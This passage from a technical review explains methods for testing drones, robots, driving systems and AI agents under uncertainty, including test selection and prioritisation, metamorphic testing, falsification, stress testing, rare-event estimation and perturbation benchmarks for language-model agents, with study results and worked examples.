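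| After the press | Button normal | Button not normal | Model names no source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring starts | Known outcome with its expected source | Known outcome without its source | Known outcome, source unknown |
| Monitoring does not start, as the model allows | Known alternative despite the source | Known alternative, source absent | Known alternative, source unknown |
| Neither | Unknown uncertainty | Unknown uncertainty | Unknown uncertainty |

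In Zhang and colleagues' example, the button is normal and monitoring starts, so the result is a known outcome with its expected source. Two other results would be known outcomes with a new source. If monitoring started although the button was broken, something missing from the model must have started it, or the check on the button was wrong. If monitoring failed to start although the button was normal, something else must have stopped it.

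If the system ends up in neither modelled state, for example because the alarm goes off as soon as the resident presses the button, the test reports an unknown uncertainty. Someone has to investigate each case, because the verdict doesn't identify the cause. It could be an unlisted condition, a software bug, a fault in the test equipment or a badly chosen invariant. For instance, a drone that shuts off its motors 35 cm from the centre of the pad is neither Landed nor Holding, so the test would report an unknown uncertainty even though the drone only missed a 30 cm limit.

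These verdicts could expose glare from the wet pad in two ways. If glare sends the drone into the flower bed, the outcome matches no modelled state. If it makes the drone hold in still air, the outcome is known but its known source, a gust, is absent. But if a gust strikes at the same moment, the hold will look like an effect of the gust. UncerTest can reveal an unlisted condition only if that condition is present in the test environment, so tests in a simulator without low sun would not reveal the glare.

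### What the experiment found

The experiment covered one GeoSports use case and four from the warehouse, each with 6 to 11 modelled uncertainties. The two industrial partners had previously tested these systems with hand-written tests that did not account for uncertainty.

The tests left out parts of the real setting. GeoSports tracks players of bandy, a relative of ice hockey, but test rigs carried the devices instead of players, and the team tested only the positioning system. In the warehouse tests, simulators replaced the cranes and other machines, and emulators replaced physical actions such as placing a pallet on a conveyor. Conditions that these substitutes did not reproduce could not affect the results.

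Zhang and colleagues first compared eight search algorithms with random selection, running each algorithm 100 times on every problem. The SPEA2 algorithm came first or tied for first in 18 of the 20 combinations of use case and uncertainty objective, and second in the other two. Random selection came last or tied for last in all 20. The team repeated only the search 100 times, and ran each selected test on the actual systems once.

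They then compared five strategies: the loop-free tests, and SPEA2's selections under each of the four uncertainty objectives. They judged the "number of uncertainties" objective the best overall. It kept 683 of the 4,148 tests, which took about 36 hours to run:

| Use case | Loop-free tests | Tests up to the set length | Kept by the best strategy | Unknown uncertainties it observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
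| Warehouse 1 | 20 | 420 | 22 | 13 |
| Warehouse 2 | 8 | 776 | 106 | 0 |
| Warehouse 3 | 5 | 857 | 138 | 0 |
| Warehouse 4 | 5 | 296 | 24 | 0 |
| GeoSports | 5 | 1,799 | 393 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the result in two percentages. The first is that the best strategy observed 51% more uncertainties due to unknown sources than the other strategies did. These uncertainties are known outcomes that occurred without any named source. The 51% is the average of 16 ratios, four for each use case except the third warehouse case, whose model had no named sources. Each ratio is the difference between two strategies' counts divided by their sum. In the second warehouse case, the best strategy observed 109 such outcomes and the "unique uncertainties" strategy 33, which gives (109 − 33)/(109 + 33), or 54%. As an ordinary percentage increase, 109 is 230% more than 33.

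The best strategy's advantage over the other searches came mostly from running more tests. Across those four use cases, it yielded 2.7 of these outcomes per test, compared with between 2.4 and 2.5 for the other three. Its yield per hour of testing was within the range of the other three. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend it when time is plentiful, and the "unique uncertainties" strategy when it is not.

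The second figure, that the best strategy observed 118% more unknown uncertainties than there were known ones, should be 18% more. It comes entirely from the first warehouse case, where 13 steps ended in an unmodelled state and the model contained 11 uncertainties, and 13 is 118% of 11. The figure also compares occurrences with distinct uncertainties, and all 13 occurrences could have had the same cause. No strategy found an unknown uncertainty in the other four use cases.

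In the first warehouse case, even the simple rule did well. The 20 loop-free tests found 10 unknown occurrences in 216 seconds, compared with 13 in 291 seconds for the best strategy. The belief-degree strategy found the most, 16, but took 519 seconds. With one run per test, differences this small may be due to chance.

The tests also revealed 15 occurrences of errors in the warehouse system. This total covers all five strategies, so a test that several strategies selected may count more than once. Confidentiality prevented Zhang and colleagues from describing the errors or the unknown uncertainties, so readers can't tell whether the 13 occurrences came from the surroundings, the software or the simulators.

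The GeoSports result is perhaps the most useful to a tester. Tests using the best strategy produced 1,767 known outcomes, but the source named in the model was present in only 569 of them (32%). The modellers had foreseen these outcomes but, in most cases, not their cause. Zhang and colleagues advise modellers in this position to work with people who know the system to find the missing sources and add them to the model.

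### Which tests to run first

Even the reduced test sets took too long for the partners to run, particularly because an uncertain outcome may not appear on the first attempt. If the drone has an independent 10% chance of breaking off each gusty descent, the testers need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed UncerPrio, which orders tests so that the most informative come first.

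UncerPrio uses the same kinds of objectives as the reduction, but it measures effort by running time and gives early tests more weight. In a sequence of 100 tests, the first counts fully and the last a hundredth as much. The researchers tried the four uncertainty objectives singly and in pairs, in ten combinations, with time budgets from 10% to 100% of the full running time. They used the complete sets of length-limited tests from the same five use cases. Four search algorithms produced significantly better results than random search in 97% of 2,000 comparisons on one measure of quality, and in 81% on another.

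The best combination was belief degree with the number of uncertainties. It came first in four of the five use cases, judged by how many uncertainties the tests observed and how early they observed them. In the third warehouse case, where an average test takes 11 minutes, three other combinations did better.

It is not clear why belief degree helped. Its correlation with the number of uncertainties observed in a test lay between −0.05 and 0.11, so the experts' confidence barely predicted how many would appear. The number of modelled uncertainties was a better predictor in three use cases, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.86, but was useless in the other two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that belief degree may separate tests that contain equally many uncertainties, but this explanation needs separate evidence because the correlations for belief degree are so low.

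A test order that produces many observed uncertainties early may not expose faults early, because an observed uncertainty is often a normal success, such as monitoring starting when the resident presses the button. The researchers left the link between uncertainties and bugs for future work.

People who test neural networks usually order their tests the other way round. As *FAST* (2024) explains, they start with the inputs for which the network's output is least certain, because those outputs are most likely to be wrong. These methods rank tests by the spread of the network's own output, whereas UncerPrio uses an expert's belief about the whole system. They therefore put inputs that the network gets wrong with high confidence near the end of the order, a problem that *FAST* is designed to reduce.

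For learned robot controllers, *VLAMotor* (2026) instead measures how far a test input is from the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation. For the drone, a landing on a wet, shiny pad would probably be far from the pilots' dry landings and so be tested sooner, even if the network were confident. But a person or program must first have included a wet pad among the candidate tests.

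### Judging behaviour that an invariant cannot describe

UncerTest's verdicts depend on state invariants, and the invariant for the Landed state checks only the drone's motors and position. A drone that clips a hedge, drops the last metre and bounces onto the pad satisfies it. Testers should add limits on touchdown speed and contact with objects, though no list of such limits will be complete.

A test that checks only the end state can pass a robot arm that performed its task badly. A vision-language-action model is a learned controller that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the apple", into arm movements. Benchmarks usually check only whether the object ends up in the right place. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) had three experts grade 908 simulated runs that had passed such a check.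 In some of these runs, the robot collided with objects or dropped them repeatedly, and in others it seemed to have succeeded by luck. On the picking-up task, the experts rated 117 of 384 successful runs as low quality.

The researchers also tested 13 automatic measures, including the spread of the model's output probabilities and the jerkiness of its commands. Several correlated moderately to strongly with the experts' grades, so testers could use them to decide which successful runs to watch. Testers can account for lucky successes more simply, by repeating each test and reporting a success rate instead of a single pass or fail.

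With metamorphic testing, the tester doesn't have to define good behaviour in full. The tester runs a test, changes the input in a way whose effect is easy to predict, runs the test again and compares the two results. For example, placing a garden chair five metres from the pad should barely change the drone's path, while moving the pad one metre should shift the path by about a metre.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, applied five such relations to five learned controllers in simulation. They rephrased the instruction, added an irrelevant object, changed the lighting, negated the instruction or moved the target. They began with 1,864 runs that had passed the usual goal check and created five variants of each, 9,320 in all. For each pair they measured the distance between the two paths of the robot's hand. The goal check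 and the relations often disagreed, and the extent depended on how much deviation the researchers tolerated:

| Tolerance | Only the goal check failed | Only the relation failed | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 20 cm | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 30 cm | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The researchers set the three tolerances near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. At these tolerances, 77%, 48% and 25% of the pairs violated their relation, but these shares mostly reflect the choice of tolerance and can't serve as failure rates. The kinds of failure are more informative. In a sample of 192, the goal check mainly caught unfinished tasks, while the relations also exposed collisions, unstable movements and needless detours. Adding an irrelevant object produced the most violations in most combinations of controller and task.

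The drone's testers could set a better-founded tolerance by repeating the landing many times under unchanged conditions and measuring how much the path varies. They would still need the ordinary check on where the drone lands, because if glare sends it into the flower bed both with and without the garden chair, the two paths match and the relation holds.

A second AI model can also watch the test and judge the result. Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, showed GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms, half of them failures, and asked whether the robot had completed its task. For a safety test, the worst mistake is to pass a failed run. The precision and recall in the paper imply that GPT-4.1 passed 2% to 16% of the failed runs, depending on the task, and Gemini 18% to 57%. GPT-4.1 was also stricter with successful runs, rejecting 25% to 75% of them.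 Typical mistakes were to pass a robot that almost finished the task or one that put the wrong drink can in the basket.

Both models graded quality poorly, agreeing with the experts on 48% of runs at best and 19% at worst. They were nearly always confident, even when wrong, so a tester could not use their confidence to decide which verdicts to check. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better. A strict model costs about three cents and takes about seven seconds per video, so it is already useful for sorting large numbers of runs if people review the ones it rejects and a sample of the ones it passes.

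A learned controller also needs a different measure of test quality, because tests that cover every transition in the diagram may exercise very little of what the network has learned. Mutation analysis measures test quality by adding faults to the software and counting how many of the faulty versions the tests expose. *UAMTERS* (2026) adapts it to robot software that contains neural networks, with scores that also account for the network's uncertainty. In three industrial-level case studies, these scores distinguished good test sets from weak ones more effectively than traditional mutation scores. The method has not yet been extended to vision-language-action models.

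## Searching simulated conditions for failures

After one landing in a 9 m/s gust, the drone's testers still know little about how it would land in an 11.5 m/s gust, or in two weaker gusts a second apart. They can simulate thousands of combinations, but a descent with ten gusts has ten billion, even if each gust is limited to ten strengths. They need a search that uses the results so far to choose the next run.

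The right search depends on what they want to know. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three aims: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A search for any failure tends to head for the worst one, because it scores each run by how badly it went. Engineers who have to repair the controller also want failures that differ from one another, so that they don't fix the same weakness fifty times. That makes four aims:

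| Aim | Method | What the search favours |
|---|---|---|
| The worst failure | Falsification | Runs that break the requirement by the widest margin |
| The likeliest failure | Adaptive stress testing | Failures that need only probable disturbances |
| A varied set of failures | Novelty or curiosity-driven search | Behaviour or situations unlike those already seen |
| How often failure occurs | Importance sampling | Runs that fail, each weighted by its natural probability |

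A method that works well for one aim can work badly for another. The worst failure may require winds that never occur in a customer's garden, and an engineer can't work out what to repair from a failure probability of 1 in 30,000.

### Falsification

Falsification needs a requirement that a computer can score. Engineers often write it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. The requirement might be that the drone stays within 1 m of the vertical line above the pad throughout the descent and touches down within 30 cm of the pad's centre.

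A robustness score replaces the verdict "true" or "false" with a margin. For the touchdown condition, the margin is 30 cm minus the drone's distance from the centre. For a condition that must hold throughout the flight, the score is the smallest margin at any moment. For two conditions joined by "and", it is the smaller of the two scores. If the drone drifts at most 70 cm and the limit is 100 cm, its drift margin is 30 cm. If it then lands 22 cm from the centre, its touchdown margin is 8 cm, so its robustness score is 8 cm. A negative score means the drone broke the requirement.

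The search then looks for the wind that gives the lowest score:

1. Describe the wind by a few numbers, such as its speed at five evenly spaced moments, with straight lines in between. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) mentions this as a common simplification.
2. Simulate the landing and calculate its robustness.
3. If the score is negative, report the failure and stop, or continue in order to find a worse one.
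4. Otherwise change the wind speeds slightly and repeat, keeping changes that lower the score. A widely used variant, simulated annealing, sometimes keeps a change that raises the score, which helps the search leave a dead end.

Unlike a pass or fail result, the score can guide the search because it shows how close each landing came to failing. Landings 5 cm and 28 cm from the centre both pass, but the wind that produced the 28 cm landing is a better starting point for finding a failure.

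A search that finds no violation is weak evidence of safety. For its experiments, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) selects requirements that simulated annealing could violate in 55% to 90% of attempts. The other 10% to 45% of attempts missed a violation that existed.

Falsification also tends to settle on one failure and leave the rest unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out. The basic version ignores how likely conditions are, so the worst landing it finds for the drone will probably have all five wind speeds at the edge of the permitted range, in the order that is hardest to handle.

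### Adaptive stress testing

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) define the target of adaptive stress testing as the most probable input that leads to a failure. They use the method to test collision avoidance on ships, with a neural network steering the other vessels.

The method trains such a network as an opponent, which disturbs the system at every moment of a run. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, reward it as follows:

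1. For each disturbance $a$, the opponent receives $\log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the probability density of that disturbance. Improbable disturbances therefore cost more.
2. If the run ends in a collision, there is no further penalty.
3. If it ends without one, the opponent receives $-\alpha - c\,d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance to another vehicle during the run, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are weights that the testers choose. A near miss thus costs less than a wide one.
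4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the opponent to earn more, and the next run begins.

The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the opponent gets the highest reward for the most likely sequence that causes a collision. Suppose the drone misses its pad if it meets either one gust of strength 4 followed by calm or two gusts of strength 2.5. If the gusts are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the log-probabilities are −8 and −6.25, plus a shared constant. The pair of moderate gusts is nearly six times as likely, and a tester who looked only at extreme gusts would not find it.

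Warner and colleagues, from Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics, tried the method on Torc's commercial planner. The planner selects paths by a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them, so it is not a learned controller. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. The planner never crashed in plain sampling, whereas a simple formula-based driver model of the kind used in earlier demonstrations crashed in 40% of runs.

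The researchers also tried diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). It trains a generative network on sequences of position errors, draws new sequences from it, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the network on those, and repeats. The three methods performed as follows:

| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Evaluation runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
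|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | None | 2,000 | 0% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Plain sampling took 26 hours, while the other two methods took 14 to 17 hours each, including training. The 94.6% and 3.1% are not accident rates, because the search chose the errors.

Adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely failures, but the collisions it found required much less probable errors than those DiFS found. The reward weights are one likely reason, because a heavy penalty for runs without a collision makes almost any collision worthwhile, however improbable. In preliminary trials with $\alpha$ = 1,000, 72% of runs ended in a collision, with an average log-probability of −2,124. With $\alpha$ = 10,000, collisions rose to 96% and the log-probability fell to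 −5,360. The opponent also made errors before the collision that did not contribute to it, which Warner and colleagues call a known weakness of reinforcement learning. The collisions from adaptive stress testing all followed a similar pattern, whereas DiFS found more varied ones.

### Novelty and curiosity

A long list of failures can contain few distinct ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite a case in which the test generator DoppelTest produced 330 driving scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents, but only four of the accidents were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that should not have affected the driving.

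A tool called Enki searches for variety directly. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describes how it works on raindrops that partly cover a camera lens:

1. Create ten random raindrops, each defined by its position, radius and blur.
2. Add each raindrop to a sample of images and record how the neural network behaves, including its accuracy on each type of object and which of its neurons become active.
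3. Calculate each raindrop's novelty, the average distance between its behaviour record $b$ and the three most similar records $b_1, b_2, b_3$ in an archive: $\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\lVert b-b_j\rVert$.
4. Add sufficiently novel raindrops to the archive, which holds 50, and drop those that contribute least to its variety.
5. Combine and slightly alter the more novel raindrops to make the next generation, and repeat for 50 generations.

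Enki compares the network's behaviour, so two raindrops that look almost the same both stay in the archive if the network handles one well and the other badly. After 30 generations, the archive consisted mostly of large raindrops near the centre of the image, where a small change made the most difference.

Langford tested Enki on two networks that recognise objects in images but are not controllers. An image classifier was 18 percentage points less accurate with Enki's raindrops than with random ones. The share of objects found by a detector trained on driving scenes was 7 percentage points lower. For the drone, the behaviour record could hold the distance from the pad, the speed at touchdown and the duration of the landing. The first landing in the flower bed would then score as much more novel than the fiftieth.

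*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CureFuzz, which looks for unfamiliar situations rather than unfamiliar behaviour. It measures unfamiliarity with two small neural networks. The first, $T$, has fixed random parameters, and the second, $P$, learns to reproduce the first one's output for every situation that occurs in the tests. The second network's error for a situation $s$, $\lVert T(s)-P(s)\rVert^2$, is small for situations that have occurred often and large for new ones, so it serves as a curiosity score.

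CureFuzz starts with up to two hours of random scenarios and then repeats a cycle for 12 hours:

1. Pick a stored scenario. Scenarios are more likely to be picked if the controller performed poorly in them, if they scored high on curiosity, or if a tiny change to the start led to a very different end.
2. Change the scenario slightly and discard it if it is invalid or begins with a crash.
3. Run the controller and calculate the average curiosity score over the run.
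4. If the controller crashes, record the scenario. If not, store it for later use when it was unfamiliar enough or the controller did worse than before.

He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with two earlier tools, MDPFuzz and G-Model, on five learned controllers in simulation. The table shows the average number of crashes over five repetitions:

| Learned controller | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | Distinct crashes with CureFuzz |
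|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, trained by reinforcement | 120 | 158 | 295 | 89 |
| Car, trained by imitation | 86 | 113 | 181 | 60 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 183 | 138 | 268 | 17 |
| Three cooperating agents | 52 | 185 | 85 | 85 |
| Two-legged walker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 658 |

CureFuzz found the most crashes in four of the five cases. G-Model found the most in the case with the cooperating agents, but many of its crashes occurred near the edge of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out.

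The researchers laid a grid over the space of situations and counted all crashes in the same cell as one, so the number of distinct crashes depends partly on how fine the grid is. For the first car, CureFuzz found 10 distinct crashes with five divisions per dimension, 30 with ten and 89 with a hundred. Testers should therefore compare counts only between methods that use the same grid, and look at the failures before deciding how many separate repairs they need.

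### Estimating how often failure occurs

To estimate the probability of failure, the testers need to know how likely each condition is. Suppose one gust variable $Z$ describes the wind and follows a standard normal distribution, and the drone misses its pad whenever $Z$ exceeds 4. The failure probability $p$ is then 0.0000317, or about one landing in 31,600.

With plain sampling, the testers draw $n$ gusts from the normal distribution and count the failures. The estimate of the failure probability $p$ has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 3.2 million runs. At ten seconds per simulated landing, a single computer would need a year. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a similar figure, about ten million runs for a probability of 1 in 100,000.

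Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so:

1. Choose a proposal, a distribution that produces many failures. Here it can be a normal distribution centred on 4, so that half of the landings fail.
2. Draw gusts from the proposal and simulate the landings.
3. Weight each failure by its natural probability density divided by its density under the proposal. In this example the weight is $e^{8-4z}$, so a failure in a gust of 4.2 counts as only 0.00015 of a failure.
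4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs, including the successful landings.

The average is still correct, and it varies far less. The mean squared weight, with successes counted as zero, is $e^{16}P(Z>8)$, or about 5.5 times $p^2$. The relative variance of a single run is therefore 4.5, so reaching the same 10% error takes about $4.5/0.1^2 = 450$ runs, or 75 minutes of computing instead of a year.

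In practice, nobody knows in advance that failures begin at 4. Adaptive importance sampling starts with a rough proposal and improves it using the samples already drawn. Subset simulation instead splits the rare event into a chain of more common ones. A tenth of all gusts exceed 1.28, a tenth of those exceed 2.33, and two more such steps lead to 3.72. About 32% of the gusts above 3.72 also exceed 4. Multiplying $0.1^4$ by 0.317 gives the same 0.0000317, but each step only has to find events with a probability of at least one in ten. In the review *From Research to Practice* (2026), professional testers of driving systems said they already used similar techniques. Their main difficulty was the large number of variables in a traffic scenario.

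The 10% error covers only chance in the sampling. If the real gusts have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is about 0.000138, more than four times the estimate. More simulation runs would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't correct the assumed gust distribution. That assumption matters most in the distribution's tail, where the testers have the fewest wind readings. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) makes the related criticism that rare-event methods commonly assume simplified random models, which can make the simulation less realistic. The testers can reuse their 450 landings to estimate a failure probability for each gust distribution they consider plausible, recalculating only the weights.

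A controller built on a language model can also fail by chance in an unchanged environment, because the model picks its words at random from a distribution. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adapts importance sampling to this case by altering the model's parameters until the unwanted output becomes common, then using the altered model as the proposal distribution. The paper evaluates the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and on more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion. The method measures only failures caused by the model's own randomness, so testers still have to vary the environment separately.

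### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

The gust example assumed that every gust above 4 causes a failure and every weaker one is harmless. Testers of conventional machines often assume that a machine that survives the worst case will also survive milder ones, so they test only the worst case. This assumption may not hold for learned controllers. *Gimitest*'s pole-balancing controller failed from easier starting positions than ones it had mastered.

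Li, Sifakis and colleagues looked for the same problem in driving systems. Suppose a car waits 20 m before the point where its road joins a main road. At its full acceleration of 2.5 m/s², it needs 4 seconds to get there. If another car approaches on the main road at 15 m/s, the waiting car has just enough time to go first when the other car is 60 m from the junction. At 70 m the task is easier, since every safe way of going first at 60 m is still safe. Li and colleagues call a driving system rational if, whenever it passes a harder test of this kind, it also passes the easier ones.

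One study tested eight openly available driving systems in simulated merges, lane changes and two kinds of junction. Four were modular systems, with separate components for tasks such as planning, and four were AI systems that use learned networks from end to end. All four AI systems had accidents or other safety failures in tests that were easier than ones they had passed. Each had these failures in one or two types of scenario, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests of that type. Among the modular systems, only Apollo had such failures, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

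Failures near the limit were much more common. All eight systems sometimes went first when there was too little time, and Transfuser, an AI system, did so in 71.5% of tests at junctions with yield signs. The failures in easier tests are more troublesome because testers can't predict them from the situation. Irrelevant details can also change a decision. LMDrive, another AI system, merged safely ahead of a car 35 m away, but waited when the researchers added a second car 10 m behind the first.

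This weakens Warner and colleagues' argument that a better sensor should make their truck at least as safe. Their reasoning was that they had chosen position errors as large as the sensor specification allows. The argument would hold if the planner always coped better with smaller errors, but testers would have to check that.

It can also ruin an importance sampling estimate. Suppose the drone fails not only above 4 but also in moderate gusts between 1.0 and 1.1, perhaps because the pilots' demonstrations included few of them. Such gusts occur in 2.3% of landings, so the true failure probability is over 700 times the earlier figure. But a proposal centred on 4 rarely produces these moderate gusts. With 450 runs, there is a 79% chance that none occurs, and the testers would then report a failure probability of about 0.00003 with a small error bar.

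The remedy is to run some of the tests in ordinary weather. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) draw each test from natural conditions with a fixed probability, and otherwise from conditions in which a trained model predicts a failure. If the drone's testers drew half of their 450 gusts from the natural distribution, they would see about five failures in the moderate band and have less than a 1% chance of seeing none.

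### Separating mistakes from impossible tasks

A search for failures will easily produce tests that no controller could pass. If the drone can fly no faster than 15 m/s and a steady wind blows at 20 m/s, it will miss the pad whatever the network does. Retraining the network on such cases would waste time.

Differential testing gives the same task to two independent systems and compares the results. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, use it in a tool called AIProbe:

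1. Generate varied environments and tasks. AIProbe divides the range of each parameter into equal intervals and samples from all of them, so that even a small set covers every range.
2. Let a planner search the simulator for any sequence of actions that completes the task safely. The planner may use the same actions as the controller but knows nothing of its training.
3. Run the controller on the tasks that the planner solved.
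4. If the controller fails one of these, record a controller error. If the planner found no solution, record the task as infeasible.

In one experiment by Mehta and colleagues, three learned agents had to reach three landmarks without colliding. Of about 10,000 tasks, 48 were infeasible and the agents failed 98 others, so about a third of the apparent failures were on tasks that could not be completed. When the agents could not observe one another's positions, agent errors rose to about 4,700.

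In another, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The agent planned its route with a correct model of the grid rather than using a learned controller. Lava blocked every route in about 6,800 of the 10,000 tasks, and the agent completed all the rest. Without the planner, a tester could have blamed the agent for thousands of failures it did not cause. AIProbe found more distinct failures than CureFuzz in four of five test domains, but these totals include infeasible tasks, so they do not show that AIProbe found more controller errors.

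The planner may run out of time on a task that has a solution. This may be why only about 2,300 of 10,000 tasks in the game Flappy Bird are classified as feasible or infeasible in the published counts. The planner may also solve a task that no real controller could, because it can try an action, observe the result, then go back and try another. A planner for the drone would find that a gust arrives half a second before touchdown and move upwind in advance, but the network has no information about the gust before it arrives. A fairer planner would choose its actions using only what the drone's sensors have recorded so far.

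A calculation can sometimes replace the planner. Warner and colleagues calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each of nine DiFS collisions. Four required more than 7 m/s², which was more than its brakes could deliver, so they classed these as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. But the required braking passed this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average. A better planner might have reacted sooner, so the calculation does not rule out an earlier mistake.

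### From the simulator to the real system

A controller may fail in simulation only because the simulator is inaccurate. The simulated wind may change faster than real wind, or the simulated drone may respond more slowly than the real one. It is more dangerous when a landing succeeds in simulation but fails in a real garden. The testers therefore have to repeat some of the simulated tests with the real drone, but they can run only a few.

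*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a few real tests to correct the results of many simulated ones. Suppose 20 real landings in similar wind end an average of 18 cm from the centre, and simulations of the same landings average 12 cm. Another 1,000 simulated landings in such wind average 15 cm. The 20 winds were evidently a little easier than usual, so the estimate for the real drone should be above 18 cm. To get this estimate, the method multiplies the 3 cm difference between the two simulated averages by $\beta$ and adds the result to 18 cm. The value of $\beta$ depends on how closely simulated and real results vary together. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the estimate is 20.4 cm. If the simulated and real results are unrelated, $\beta$ is zero and the simulations don't affect the estimate.

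In each round, the full method trains a model on the real results so far and uses the model's predictions in place of real results when it makes the correction. It then looks for scenarios unlike those already tested, keeps the ones with high predicted severity, groups them, and runs one from each group on the real system.

Parashar and colleagues tried this method on a four-legged robot with a learned walking controller, using a simulator as the system that takes fewer resources to test. The robot had to follow speed commands, and a large enough tracking error counted as a failure. About 60% of the method's 30 tests, ten of which were random, were failures, compared with 50% for an existing method called BAMS. With only two repetitions, this difference could be due to chance. The new method also found severe failures in about 20% of its tests, while BAMS found none.

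A test that uses fewer resources has to resemble the full test where failures occur. For driving planners, playback of recorded traffic stood in for closed-loop simulation. The correlation between the two was only about 0.15 in regions with failures, so the recordings added little. In a test of object detection that used synthetic copies of real driving scenes, the correlation was about 0.5, and the synthetic tests raised the share of real failures that the trained model recognised from 18% to 49%.

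Testers can also use a learned world model as the simulator. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what will happen after each action, such as what the drone's camera will show next. Engineers don't have to write the physics and graphics by hand, but it is harder to judge whether the simulation is valid. The model's predictions become the input for its next predictions, so its errors can compound as a controller's do. A search for failures makes this worse because a wrongly predicted crash scores as well as a genuine one, so the search will collect the model's mistakes along with the controller's. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches a learned model of a system's dynamics and also uses experiments on the system itself. The drone's testers should likewise confirm any failure from a world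 model in a conventional simulator or a real flight before anyone retrains the controller to prevent it.

All of these methods search only the conditions that the simulator can express and the testers allow to vary. Within that space they can find failures that nobody foresaw. For example, if the simulator calculates reflections and the testers let the search change the height of the sun and the wetness of the pad, it may well discover that glare hides the marking. But a simulator that draws every pad as dry and matt can't produce the glare. Enki has the same limit, because Langford could search for troublesome raindrops only after someone had thought of rain on the lens and written a function to draw it.

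## Changing the software environment around AI agents

The drone's testers have to imitate wind and light in a simulator, but a language model agent's environment is software, so its testers can change it directly. They usually give the agent a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and change the container's files, programs or settings.

An AI agent may type commands into a terminal, click on web pages, or call tools, which are functions that a developer has made available to it. In each case it relies on expectations from its training, any of which can turn out to be false. A file may have moved, a tool may have new parameters, an administrator may have withdrawn a permission, or a familiar command may behave slightly differently. The environment can also change while the agent is thinking. In one test in *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a login code on a web page changes from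 5858 to 2860 while the agent deliberates, and the agent types the old code.

### Fixed lists of disturbances

Most testers start from a list of disturbances written in advance. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses five: documentation that no longer matches the tool, calls garbled on their way to the tool, tools that crash or time out, results in an unexpected format, and sources that contradict each other. *WebPageBench* (2026) has 87 variants of 25 browser tasks, and 82 of the variants change exactly one control on the page. If an agent succeeds on the original task but fails on one of these variants, the tester knows to examine how it handled the changed control.

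*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) alters one of four inputs to an agent (the user's request, the written procedures, the record of earlier interaction or the description of the tools) by removing something, adding something irrelevant or making something false. The study tested all 12 combinations on ten models, with 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on office work in banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on tasks across software applications. Two of the stronger models lost less on the office work: GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2. With 25 unaltered tasks per benchmark, each task is worth four points, so small differences between models mean little.

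A fixed list of disturbances makes agents easy to compare, because they all face the same ones. But a disturbance may not affect a given agent. If testers slow down a tool that the agent never calls, the test doesn't measure how it handles slow tools. This problem is worse in a terminal than with a short menu of tools, because an agent can usually complete the same task with many different commands.

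### Breaking the assumptions of a successful run

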